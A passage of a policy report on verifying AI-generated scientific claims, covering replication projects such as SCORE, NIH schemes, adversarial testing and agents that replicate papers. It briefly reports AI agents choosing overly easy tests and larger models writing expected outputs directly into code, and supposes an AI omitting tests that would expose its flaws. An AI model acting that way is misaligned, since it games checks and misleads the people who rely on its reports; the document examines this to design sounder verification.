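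Astra's answers averaged about $2.30 each, while a typical problem takes a world expert up to a day. For many of these problems, the obvious way to check an answer without relying on AI is to work it out again, which takes far more resources than Astra used to produce it. Specialists had already done that work for the problems in this test, but someone would have to pay an expert to do it for a new problem.

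### How many attempts lie behind a success

Chandra and colleagues report every problem in their set, and Si and colleagues report every completed project, so readers can calculate a success rate, which they cannot do from announcements of single discoveries. The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September came from a search of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*). Claude's agents picked out 3,500 candidate systems and cut the list to 20 for further study (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026), and the announcement was about one of those 20.

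Yoon and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, show that the unusual stretch of DNA is highly active when a virus that carries it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This confirms that the pattern exists and is in use. Its function was still unknown in October, and the test did not show whether the system can edit genes or do anything else useful.

An unplanned check came from Copenhagen. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre had worked on the system for four years. He told Hunt that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, in which the team had used Claude. The match is good evidence that the finding is real if the two groups reached it separately, but it cannot serve as a check if Claude learned about the system from the team. Anthropic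 denies that this happened. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the company's statements that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre has not alleged deliberate copying. Outsiders cannot determine whether Claude learned from the team's work, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use an unpublished result as a test.

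Selective reporting can make a lucky result look like evidence of skill. If luck alone decided which picks worked, the liver fibrosis result would have had a 30% chance of looking as good as it did. A company that ran ten such projects would then have a 97% chance of getting at least one result that good, and could publish only that one. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but a success is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts, and a developer has a motive to leave that number out. Kirgis and colleagues raise the same problem with AI-written papers that pass peer review, since a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances.

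Even together, these cases don't give a success rate for AI candidates in the laboratory. They show that some biomedical proposals survive a first test, that Astra is excellent at well-defined calculations, and that an idea's appeal before testing is a poor guide to how it will turn out. Studies by human researchers often fail to replicate too, so a failed AI candidate does not by itself show that AI is worse.

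### Confirming a claim and establishing safety

Each of these checks tested a stated claim. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience measured whether Claude's proteins bind their targets. A binding test doesn't show whether the protein also binds to something in the heart or triggers an immune reaction after the third dose. Anthropic did not claim that it does, and no early-stage project would test for all of that. But the safety argument for more testing depends on catching harms that nobody mentioned.

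Showing that a protein binds its target takes one good measurement, repeated a few times. It takes far more evidence to show that the protein does no harm, because that claim covers every tissue, dose, patient, combination with other drugs and length of use, and an experiment can sample only a few of those. In the model of You and colleagues, κ, the decisiveness of the evidence, therefore has to describe a test and a claim together. A binding test can have a κ near 1 for binding and near 0 for long-term safety, so a funder that counts completed tests would not learn how decisive they are for each claim.

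The rarer a harm is, the more people a trial needs to detect it. If a harm affects a share p of people, the chance that a trial of n people contains no case of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So even if nobody is harmed in a trial of 300 people, the treatment could still harm 1 person in 100. If the harm affects 1 in 10,000, the same trial has only a 3% chance of including any cases. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 people, and a single case may not be enough to reveal the harm if some people get the same illness anyway.

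More laboratories and larger trials help detect rare harms, but they cannot detect harms that appear after a trial ends. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters until 1971. Catching a harm like that requires keeping records and following people for decades after the product goes on sale. This long-term monitoring is also part of the capacity to verify scientific claims, although proposals for new laboratories rarely cover it in detail.

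Ordinary testing is still useful for safety. Many dangerous candidates fail early because they poison cells in a dish or don't do what their designers said they would. Failing a test is a good reason to stop, though passing one is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

### Who designs the test

The AI that proposes a claim often also proposes an experiment to test it. Co-Scientist supplies laboratory protocols along with its hypotheses. An AI designs nearly everything in a closed-loop laboratory, an automated laboratory where the AI uses the results of each round of experiments to choose the next. OpenAI's GPT-5 worked this way in an experiment with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

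Some evidence suggests that AI agents choose tests that are too easy. One of the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues was investigating how to control a language model's personality. It picked the traits for its own experiments, and an AI reviewer with access only to the finished paper called them "the friendliest possible case". The same reviewer objected to a finding that training a model on a harmless tone did not lead it to take harmful actions, because hardly anyone would expect such training to have that effect. The human experts also complained about hand-picked traits.

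The agent need not have intended any of this. Small, tidy datasets are quicker to use, and an agent that stops looking once a method works will tend to stop at an easy test. The agents also made the opposite mistake, giving up promising ideas after tests too weak to show whether they worked. An AI with aims of its own could do more damage, because it might know which test would expose a flaw and leave that test out of the protocol. None of the cases here involves anything like that.

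If an outside laboratory tests the samples by following the AI's protocol step by step, it may report its measurements honestly and still miss whatever the protocol misses. As in the two-test calculation, a second test that misses the same errors as the first adds nothing. The laboratory needs the freedom and the budget to choose some of the tests itself.

### Is checking easier than proposing?

Plans to expand checking rely on the assumption that people can check answers they could not have come up with. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this is not true in general. He gives the example of a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a single line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it stops. In a more practical example from arithmetic, a computer can multiply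 two enormous prime numbers in an instant, but someone who sees only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

Wentworth thinks checking becomes difficult when the checker has to deal with whatever arrives, including things built to fool the checker. Lack of expertise also makes checking difficult, because the hard part is often knowing what to ask. A person who is not a good programmer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it later. Wentworth adds that everyday experience makes checking look easier than it is, because people mostly delegate jobs whose results they can judge.

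Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thinks that checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field. Recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and testing a quantum computer is easier than building one. In response to the example of the program, Christiano argues that a buyer does not have to judge every possible program. If it isn't clear whether a program stops, the buyer can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. By the same logic, a buyer can ask whoever supplies the enormous number for its two factors as well.

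Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. Christiano argues that a security hole in a large program can be extremely difficult to find, but that others can usually confirm it without much trouble once somebody has explained it. One AI could therefore search for flaws in another's work, and people would only have to judge its reports. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a real vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after somebody had pointed it out.

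Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Wentworth also cited juries, which are unreliable even though each side's lawyer has a strong incentive to point out flaws in the other's case. The example is not very strong, because juries can reach wrong verdicts for other reasons, such as prejudice.

Separating the two kinds of claim from the previous section resolves much of the disagreement. Christiano is mostly right about claims that come with their own evidence, of which a Lean proof is the clearest example. The physics specialists also found their own errors once a conflicting answer showed them where to look. But a claim that there is no flaw does not usually come with a short proof, and fixing every flaw that a critic reports still leaves the ones no critic has found.

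Laboratory science also has cases close to what Christiano asked for. Suppose an AI correctly warns that a compound will cause cancer in twenty years. Although the AI has identified the flaw precisely, people may need most of the twenty years to confirm it. Animal tests and knowledge of similar compounds could give an earlier hint, but not certainty. A laboratory can always send the compound back, and sometimes should, but if it did so whenever long-term safety was uncertain, it would turn down most new drugs.

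The rejected agent papers partly support both Christiano and Wentworth. The original authors could tell that the papers were bad without redoing the research, as Christiano would expect. They could judge this confidently because they had spent months on the same questions, which supports Wentworth's point about expertise. On balance, Christiano's optimism seems justified for stated claims whose effects show up quickly, and Wentworth's pessimism seems justified for safety.

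### Adversarial experiments

An adversarial experiment is designed by people trying to prove a claim wrong or a candidate harmful. To set one up, a funder would first have the developer state in writing what the candidate does and under what conditions. A separate team would then choose the tests and keep them secret until the candidate is final. The team would earn a reward for each flaw that a laboratory confirms, so it would gain nothing by withholding criticism. The laboratory would also receive some samples with known faults, without being told which ones they are, to show whether it can detect faults.

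This approach uses Christiano's asymmetry. Searching for every possible side effect of a drug is hopeless, but a critic can make a specific claim that a laboratory can test directly, for example that the drug blocks the hERG channel, a protein that helps keep the heartbeat regular. The critics can be AI models, ideally from a different developer than the generator, and the laboratory determines which of them are right.

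Secrecy matters because a generator can easily prepare for a known test. Suppose a candidate fails under 1 of 100 possible conditions. If the laboratory always tests the same 10 conditions and the generator has learned to pass those, the laboratory never finds the flaw. If it draws 10 at random each time, it has only a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and a 95% chance would require testing 95 conditions. A critic with a good guess about where the flaw lies can do far better than random testing, so expertise is worth paying for.

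The evidence that adversarial experiments work for AI candidates is indirect. Palgrave and Schoop's group found the A-Lab's errors because they suspected the automated analysis and knew where such analysis tends to fail. The AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues are less reassuring. They raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers who saw only the finished papers never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were poor, this doesn't show whether they can recognise good work or simply reject everything.

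A critic that complains about everything would be expensive in a laboratory. If it makes twenty accusations against each candidate and each needs its own test, one proposal requires twenty tests, and verification pressure rises. Funders could limit this by giving each critic a fixed number of tests, or by reducing that number for critics whose accusations keep failing. Critics, whether people or AI models, will also mostly look for familiar kinds of harm.

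Adversarial testing may reveal more about a generator than about any single candidate. Suppose a generator sends out twenty candidates, each with a hidden flaw that random testing has a 10% chance of finding. The laboratory will miss most of the flaws but has an 88% chance of finding at least one. A buyer who learns of a flaw in one candidate has good reason to stop trusting the others until somebody has tested them much harder.

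## Replication projects and consortia: cost, speed and results

The outside checks described so far dealt with a handful of AI claims at a time. Replication consortia, groups of laboratories that repeat selected studies under a shared plan, have worked on a much larger scale. Their results show how many checks an organized effort completes, how long they take and what each one costs. The results don't give a failure rate for AI, because human researchers did the original studies.

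The drug company Amgen ran one of the best-known early replication efforts for its own use. Its researchers wanted to build projects on 53 breakthrough papers, and reported in 2012 that only six held up. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *How Research Funders Can Support Replication* (2026), they could not reproduce the most interesting results of the others even when they worked side by side with the original scientists. In 2015 the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, reported that about 40 of 100 psychology replications had produced results similar to the original. Mo's figure of 36% comes from the same project but is based on a different definition of success. Differing definitions have remained a problem in larger projects.

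### SCORE

The largest of these is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for it and wanted software that could rate how far to trust a claim in the social and behavioural sciences. Zimmer (2026) compares this rating to a credit score. To test the software, researchers had to find out which claims would replicate.

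The Center for Open Science drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 and set aside 1,500 of the papers for possible replication. Researchers began replicating 198 and finished 164. They chose papers they had the skills, equipment and money to replicate, so the 164 are not a random sample. Psychology, for example, made up 24% of the papers sampled but 35% of those completed. Each team's plan had to pass an internal review before the team began. Some teams collected new data, and others found existing data that the original authors had not used.

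Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 151 of 274 claims (55%) gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original when replicated. Some papers supplied several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the success rate to 49%. About 40% of papers showed no clear effect when replicated, and 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. Success rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but the samples were too small to show that any discipline did better than another.

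The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Part of the drop was predictable, because Tyner and colleagues chose only positive findings, and studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to be positive.

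The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but a much lower chance of detecting a smaller one. For example, a study of about 330 people has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 but only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that the original papers exaggerated.

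### Thirteen definitions of success

Statistical significance is only one way to score a replication. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures to the same results, and the share of papers that replicated successfully ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the measure, with a median of 49.3%.

The most generous measure of replication success is whether the original and new data, when pooled, show a significant effect. A strong original result can make the combined effect significant even if the replication is weak. The strictest measure is whether the original effect falls inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of values that fit the new data. A large, careful replication that finds a real effect half the original size would usually fail this test.

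The right measure depends on how the claim will be used. A theorist may only need to know whether an effect exists. Someone installing an AI-designed water filter needs to know whether it removes as much lead as promised, and 40% of that amount would be a failure even if the result were statistically significant. A funder should choose the measure before the experiment starts, because afterwards each side can pick the one it prefers.

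Researchers can also disagree about what it means to repeat a study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the choice depends on which feature of the stimulus matters to the claim. Studies of a molecule or a crystal are easier to repeat in this respect, because a second laboratory can at least test a sample with the same structure.

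### Time and money

The Center for Open Science's call for collaborators, *The SCORE Project* (2019), set out plans for replications or reproductions of up to 300 papers, with the first phase to be complete by June 2020. The 164 replications appeared in *Nature* almost six years after June 2020. That is about two a month over the seven years since the project started, compared with 200 a month in the worked example for the verification-pressure model. Most of the experiments must have ended well before publication, since the journal received the manuscript in March 2025, but users had to wait until publication for the results.

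The known costs are spread over several agreements. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists $6.76 million for the Center for Open Science's part, which ran to March 2023. That is about $41,000 for each of the 164 replicated papers. The true cost per replication could be lower, because the money also paid for sampling claims and rerunning old analyses, or higher, because the figure leaves out any working time paid for by the researchers' own universities. Forecasting cost extra, and the University of Melbourne's *Major new grant to investigate credibility of social research claims* puts one forecasting team's funding at up to $6.5 million.

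### Can anyone predict the result?

Human forecasters predicted replication outcomes fairly well. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and in Replication Markets, people bet on the outcomes. Their predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Each figure uses the scoring method most favorable to that project, but coin tosses would have been right only about half the time.

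Forecasts of that quality would help a consortium find more wrong claims on the same budget. Suppose that half of a large set of claims are wrong, and that forecasters are right 77% of the time about both correct and incorrect claims. A consortium with money for 164 replications would expose about 82 wrong claims if it chose at random, and about 126 if it chose only claims that the forecasters expected to fail.

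SCORE's forecasters had an easier task than the experts in Si and colleagues' study, whose scores for untested ideas were a poor guide to the finished projects. The forecasters were judging finished studies and could use their sample sizes and statistics, which an untested AI candidate doesn't have.

The software did worse. Three teams built automated systems, and none could consistently tell which claims would replicate. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Zimmer that AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before anyone could use it on its own. The teams designed these systems for a programme that began in 2019, so the result is little evidence of how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

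### Repeating laboratory experiments

SCORE's teams worked with surveys, volunteers and existing statistics. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, also led by the Center for Open Science, had to work with cells and mice. It began in 2013 with a $1.3 million foundation grant, according to Reason's *The NIH plan to strengthen ‘replication and reproducibility’ will not check anything* (2026). The organizers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers but had repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers when they finished in 2021. Fewer than half of the results held up.

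Much of the trouble came before any laboratory work. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, so the organizers had to ask the authors. For about a third of the experiments, the authors were no help or did not reply. Although other scientists had reviewed the protocols, two thirds of them needed changes after laboratory work had begun, and the laboratories could make fewer than half of those changes.

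AI could remove some of these obstacles. If a system writes out a full protocol with each candidate, as Co-Scientist does, a second laboratory would not have to search for missing details, though the cells might still fail to grow.

A failed replication is also hard to interpret in this kind of work. The original result may be wrong, or the second team may have lacked a skill or used a slightly different strain of mouse. Amgen's scientists addressed this by working alongside the original researchers, which resolves more of the doubts but makes the replication less independent.

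The average cost was $52,574 per paper. *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that this figure excludes donated materials and some administrative costs, and suggests a full cost of about $75,000.

### When a replication pays for itself

IFP also estimates which replications are worth that money. Most of the value comes from stopping other scientists from building on a false result. An average paper funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) costs about $300,000, or four times as much as a replication. The return is then

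return = p × s × 4

where p is the chance that the replication overturns the paper, and s is the amount of later research that changes direction as a result, measured in average papers. A return above 1 means that the replication does more good than spending the same money on new research. IFP gives p and the return for three papers published three years earlier, and the values of s follow from those.

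| Paper | Citations expected in 15 years | p | s | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50 | 11% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Influential and slightly doubtful | 200 | 20% | 1.7 | 1.36 |
| Very influential and doubtful | 600 | 33% | 5.8 | 7.77 |

Replication would return several times its cost if studies were chosen well, but would waste money if they were chosen at random. IFP estimates that about 9,000 of the 130,000 papers NIH funds each year are worth replicating, at a total cost of $675 million, or 1.4% of the agency's budget.

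Delay quickly reduces the return on a replication. If the replication of the influential, slightly doubtful paper arrives after six years instead of three, its return falls from 1.36 to 0.71. Every paper in SCORE was at least seven years old when the results came out.

The estimates depend on uncertain numbers. The 11% comes from reports that mostly reran or varied the original analysis, so it may be too low for laboratory work. IFP's figures suggest a failed replication cuts later citations by about 10% in the first year and 35% after a few years, so most researchers who would have cited the paper still do.

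For safety, the larger gap is that the formula counts only wasted research. IFP mentions the fraudulent DECREASE trials, which made a harmful treatment before surgery look beneficial, influenced medical guidelines and may have caused tens of thousands of deaths. A replication that prevented even a small share of those deaths would have been worth far more than the research it redirected. New AI candidates also have no citation record, so a funder would need another way to judge their importance.

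### NIH's first scheme

Public money for replication is fairly new. The Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for it about ten years ago. According to the Good Science Project, which campaigns for better research funding, a US Senate committee set aside $10 million in 2024 for NIH to start a replication programme.

NIH responded by offering up to $50,000 a study to researchers it already funded. In one version, an outside contract laboratory would do the work. Kaiser (2025) reported in *NIH sets out to double check biomedical studies* that few investigators seemed interested in having their work repeated, and NIH's *Funded Research* lists only eight awards. At the maximum grant, eight studies would cost $400,000, or 4% of the $10 million.

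The rules explain much of this. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* points out that applicants had to supply methods, protocols and special materials promptly, which in practice meant they could nominate only their own studies. Scientists had little to gain from a replication that confirmed their published result, and a failure would be unwelcome. NIH tried to reduce the risk by promising not to publish results without the investigator's consent, but that allowed researchers to hide exactly the results other people needed. The $50,000 limit was also slightly below the average cost of the cancer replications.

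Even with more volunteers, the scheme would have checked the wrong studies, because careful researchers are the most likely to sign up and anyone who has fabricated data will stay away. A scheme for AI-generated science would have the same flaw if developers chose which of their candidates went to an outside laboratory.

### R3PEATS

NIH's next plan, *R3PEATS*, was much larger. The May 2026 version proposed $161.71 million over five years, including $74.4 million for four replication centers (NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026)). Each center would have brought together several laboratories with expertise in one kind of method, such as cell tests or behavioural measurements. Scientists outside the program would have nominated important studies, and a committee of external experts would have reviewed the proposals. The centers would have spent the first year planning and started replications in the second,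 with criteria for success and failure agreed in advance. Uses listed in the accompanying slides, NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026), include confirming high-profile results before they reach the clinic and validating AI models on new data.

At IFP's price of $75,000 per replication, the centers' whole budget would have paid for about 990 replications, or roughly 250 a year once work began. That is 0.2% of the papers NIH funds each year. The real number would have been lower, because the centers also had to develop methods and write guidance.

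NIH defines two key terms differently than this report does. At NIH, "replicability" means getting the same result by repeating an experiment with the same methods, while "reproducibility" means that independent researchers reach consistent results when they test a hypothesis with several different methods. An NIH budget for "reproducibility" can therefore pay for entirely new experiments. Rerunning the original analysis, which this report calls reproduction, fits neither NIH definition well.

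NIH dropped the plan for the centers. Its Council of Councils, an advisory body made up largely of researchers the agency funds, asked for changes in January. In May, members still worried that the program would concentrate replication in a few institutions and make NIH the arbiter of which findings are strong or weak, according to *NIH Council of Councils Holds Spring Meeting* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies. A revised concept came up for a vote on 10 September (NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026)). That month NIH announced R3PEATS with a larger budget of $174 million and no replication centers.

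According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the new budget includes about $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", similar amounts for building a network and for small projects on research methods, and $38 million for awards to "rigor scholars". By the magazine's account, NIH's grantees said no when the agency asked them whether anyone should check their work.

That point has some merit, since the council's members had an obvious interest in the outcome, but their objections were reasonable. A verdict from an official center would carry a lot of weight, and SCORE's thirteen measures show how much such a verdict can depend on the scoring. Reason's claim that the program "will not check anything" also goes too far. Triangulation usually means that several teams study one question with different methods. If NIH means the same, the program would check the hypothesis independently and be less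 likely to repeat a flaw in the original method. But when the teams disagree, nobody knows whether the original experiment was wrong or the new methods measured something else.

Whether such a program lasts may matter as much as its design. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of NIH's institutes, told Zimmer that replicating key ideas would work only if the government made expensive, long-term commitments. In September, NIH also launched a simpler program, Linked Discoveries, which shows users of PubMed, its index of biomedical papers, other publications closely related to an article, including replications. The tool makes existing checks easier to find but does not add new ones, and NIH (2026) explains that it does not determine whether a finding has replicated.

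### One protocol for many laboratories

ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research, is trying to design experiments to be easier to repeat. ARPA-H's *IGoR* describes the four parts of its five-year Intelligent Generator of Research (IGoR) program. Researchers first build computer models of what causes a disease. An AI then looks for gaps in a model and designs the experiment that would best fill them. The third part turns that experiment into a standardized, step-by-step protocol. Finally, a lab from a marketplace of qualified labs runs the protocol and returns the data, which researchers use to improve the model.

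The protocol matters most for verification. If it includes every detail a laboratory needs, any qualified member of the network can run the experiment, and a second can repeat it without contacting the first. That would remove the obstacle that delayed the cancer replications at the start. A cloud laboratory works in a similar way, but in IGoR many separate laboratories would have to follow the same instructions.

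Repeating an experiment in a second laboratory under the same protocol can catch a contaminated sample or a careless measurement in the first. If the results differ, the protocol probably left something out. But if the AI has designed a flawed experiment, both laboratories will make the same mistake unless one of them is free to depart from the protocol.

ARPA-H says the system should speed up biological discovery at least tenfold. A marketplace built for speed could use nearly all its orders for new experiments, so IGoR's contribution to checking will depend on how much of its budget goes to repeating experiments. IGoR has no results yet because full proposals were due only in August 2026. ARPA-H expected so many applications that it is testing language models to help with the first review.

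### The Replication Engine

The cheapest proposal involves no laboratory work. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that AI agents check every computational paper when it is submitted to a journal. Abel Brodeur runs the Institute for Replication, which reruns published analyses, mostly in economics and political science.

In their plan, one agent extracts the results from the paper. A second checks that the authors' code runs and produces those results. A third looks for coding errors and irregularities in the data, and a fourth tests whether the main results survive reasonable changes to the analysis. The agents then give each part of the analysis a badge. Green means the regenerated output fully matches the paper, amber means minor differences, and red means a serious error or a gap in the evidence that nobody can repair. Editors and authors see the badges first and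 decide what to do, and readers see them if the journal publishes the paper.

A three-year pilot would cost $10 million, made up of $3 million a year for development and $1 million in cloud computing credits. It would check 2,500 papers in the first year and 15,000 by the end, or about $670 per paper.

| | What one check involves | Cost per paper | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication Engine | Rerunning code and varying the analysis | About $670 | Proposal |
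| SCORE | Testing claims on new or unused data | About $41,000 | 164 papers |
| NIH's first scheme | Repeating the applicant's own study | Up to $50,000 | 8 awards |
| Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology | Repeating laboratory experiments | $52,574, or about $75,000 in full | 23 papers |

The engine is about 80 to 110 times cheaper than the cancer replications because, despite its name, it mostly performs reproduction rather than new experiments. Once the software is written, each extra paper needs only computer time and perhaps some human attention. Each new experiment needs its own cells, animals or volunteers and weeks of skilled work, so the second costs nearly as much as the first. Brodeur and Barbarioli say clearly that they mean computational research, but they support their case with an estimate that irreproducible preclinical research wastes $28 billion a year. Much of that research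 consists of laboratory experiments, which their agents could not repeat.

SCORE's results suggest what the agents would find. The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely and 91% at least approximately. When researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, only 11% reproduced precisely. The engine would therefore work well for papers with shared data and code, but could do little for the rest unless journals forced authors to share.

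The fourth agent has a harder task, since experts disagree about what counts as a reasonable change. SCORE had at least five analysts examine the data behind each of 100 papers, each in their own way. Only 34% of their analyses gave nearly the same effect size as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion. A robustness badge could therefore be green or red depending on which alternative analyses the agent tried.

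Readers may also take a green badge to mean more than it does. Across SCORE, measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes a rerun may still fail with new data. Brodeur and Barbarioli want federal agencies to require badges from grantees in the third year, before the pilot ends, but they give no error rate for the agents. If 5% of 15,000 sound papers got a red badge by mistake, 750 groups of authors would have to show that their work was sound. It would be safer to measure the error rate before requiring badges.

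Even with those limits, $670 is a good price. Reruns can catch coding mistakes and missing data before anyone pays for a laboratory test, so expensive replications can be reserved for papers that have passed the easy checks.

### AI agents that replicate papers

The engine depends on agents that can do this work reliably. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) sets agents a harder task than rerunning a paper's existing code. Each of its 310 tasks removes one results figure from one of 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent must recreate the figure from the rest of the paper within an hour, using one seventh of a powerful processor. If the full experiment is too large, the agent must run a faithful smaller version.

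Falck and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on 242 of the tasks. Faraday plans the work and hands the programming to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the other 68 tasks, from scientific fields outside its training, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone in 60% of cases. The average advantage was modest, at 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. They also report that Faraday was more likely than the larger models to carry out the method a paper describes. The larger models sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code, which would defeat the purpose of a verification system because the agent would be confirming a result it had never tested.

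These scores measure the quality of an attempt, not whether an agent can recognise a false claim. An AI judge scores each attempt on five points, including how closely the new figure matches the original and how well it supports the paper's claim. The judge also scores honesty and faithful methods, but training on these scores still gives an agent an incentive to agree with the paper. The judge runs on GPT-5.5, the model that Faraday uses for programming, so the two may share blind spots. To test the judge, twenty researchers ranked some of the attempts, and they agreed that Faraday was better where the judge had said so. They received £150 per task, so even occasional human supervision would take a noticeable share of a $670 budget.

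A more useful test would include papers whose main claims are known to be wrong. SCORE has published its data and materials, including the outcomes for 164 papers. An agent could analyse the replication data without seeing the verdicts, though its developers would have to make sure it had not already read them. The most important result for safety would be how often the agent gives a false claim a green badge, which none of the scores for Faraday measure.

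## National laboratories and shared cloud laboratories

Checking whether an AI-designed alloy has the predicted crystal structure requires making the alloy and examining a sample with an instrument, because rerunning the paper's code cannot show this. Many of the best instruments belong to governments. The US Department of Energy (DOE) alone runs 28 user facilities, according to *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), a report to the president by the head of the White House science office. They include a source of intense X-rays at Argonne National Laboratory and a source of neutron beams at Oak Ridge. Governments are also starting to pay for cloud laboratories.

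Both kinds of laboratory could test AI-generated candidates for people with no stake in the result. Whether they do depends on who sets the priorities, whether anyone sets aside time for checking other people's claims, whether failed tests become public, and how much say AI developers have over access.

### How a user facility handles a request

Suppose an AI proposes a magnet without rare earth elements. A university group makes a few grams of it and wants to know whether the atoms are arranged as the AI predicted. The group sends a short proposal to a facility with a suitable X-ray instrument, explaining the question and requesting a number of hours. Staff check that the measurement is feasible and the sample is safe. Outside scientists then score the proposal on its merit, and the facility gives hours to the highest-scoring groups until none are left. Large facilities typically review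 proposals and assign hours a few times a year, so the group may wait months.

The measurement often takes hours or a few days. Facility staff help set up the instrument, and the group leaves with raw data, in this case a diffraction pattern. Working out the structure from the pattern can take weeks, and the A-Lab's software went wrong at this step. Academic users generally pay nothing if they intend to publish, while companies that want to keep their results private pay for instrument time.

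Demand varies from one instrument to the next. Users of a popular X-ray or neutron instrument may request two or three times the hours it has, while another instrument in the same building has gaps in its schedule. That would explain why Google DeepMind describes scientists struggling to get time, while Kratsios writes that some facilities operate below capacity. Where instruments are idle, admitting users faster would add checking capacity without new construction.

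Some samples are slow to measure even once they reach an instrument. In an extreme example from work on nuclear weapons materials, scientists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State processed fewer than 10 samples of an important uranium alloy in three years (PNNL, 2026). They are now building a system in which AI runs an electron microscope, analyses the images and chooses where to look next. They aim to process 10 samples every three months, at least twelve times the old rate. The work is a kind of verification, since the laboratory has to show that metal from new production methods behaves like metal from the old ones.

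Merit review favors new questions over checks of existing results, because reviewers usually reward novelty and a proposal to confirm somebody else's crystal structure offers little. Kratsios objects instead that academic review is too slow for entrepreneurs who need to validate a product before a competitor does. The report recommends that reviewers also weigh innovative potential and commercial urgency. That would help a start-up test its own material sooner, but it wouldn't help another group test that material.

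### What the Genesis Mission adds

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its goals are to connect DOE's supercomputers, AI models, instruments and data into one system, and to double the productivity of American science within a decade. All 17 of DOE's national laboratories take part. They employ about 40,000 people and receive roughly $20 billion a year, but most of that staff and funding predates the mission.

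Much of the early work is on computing. DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* describes a cloud service that stores scientific data and runs models, and a group of teams building AI models for science. Once instruments are connected to the system, an AI can read their data as it arrives and propose the next measurement.

The part closest to bench work is OPAL, the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories, a network of four laboratories that PNNL helps to lead. It will give scientists access to automated biology equipment at several sites, including a new platform at PNNL for studying microbes that live without oxygen. Chris Oehmen, one of the project's technical leads, wants researchers to be able to combine data from instruments that currently use incompatible formats, and wants the AI to look for growing conditions that are stable as well as fast. Stable conditions would make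 the work easier to repeat, because a result that depends on one exact temperature is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Ginkgo Bioworks is due to have a much larger automated laboratory, with 97 robots, running at PNNL by 2030 (Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*).

When DOE presented these plans, it had not decided who could use the mission's shared computing platform, and a group of experts was still working out how to vet users. Teams compete for research money through a $293 million funding call. Small awards of $500,000 to $750,000 last nine months, and large ones of $6 million to $15 million last three years. A team with a small award has to measure whether AI improves its research enough to justify a large one. The topics range from fusion to water supply and include autonomous laboratories, but testing other people's claims is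 not one of them.

AI companies advise on the mission's direction. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind is vice chair of the subcommittee that drew up *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues), and he helped present the part on biology. Mark Papermaster of AMD, which makes AI chips, worked on the part about fusion. Kratsios reports that DOE signed agreements with 24 organizations, including leading AI companies, in December 2025. Nothing in these documents suggests that the companies also decide who gets instrument time.

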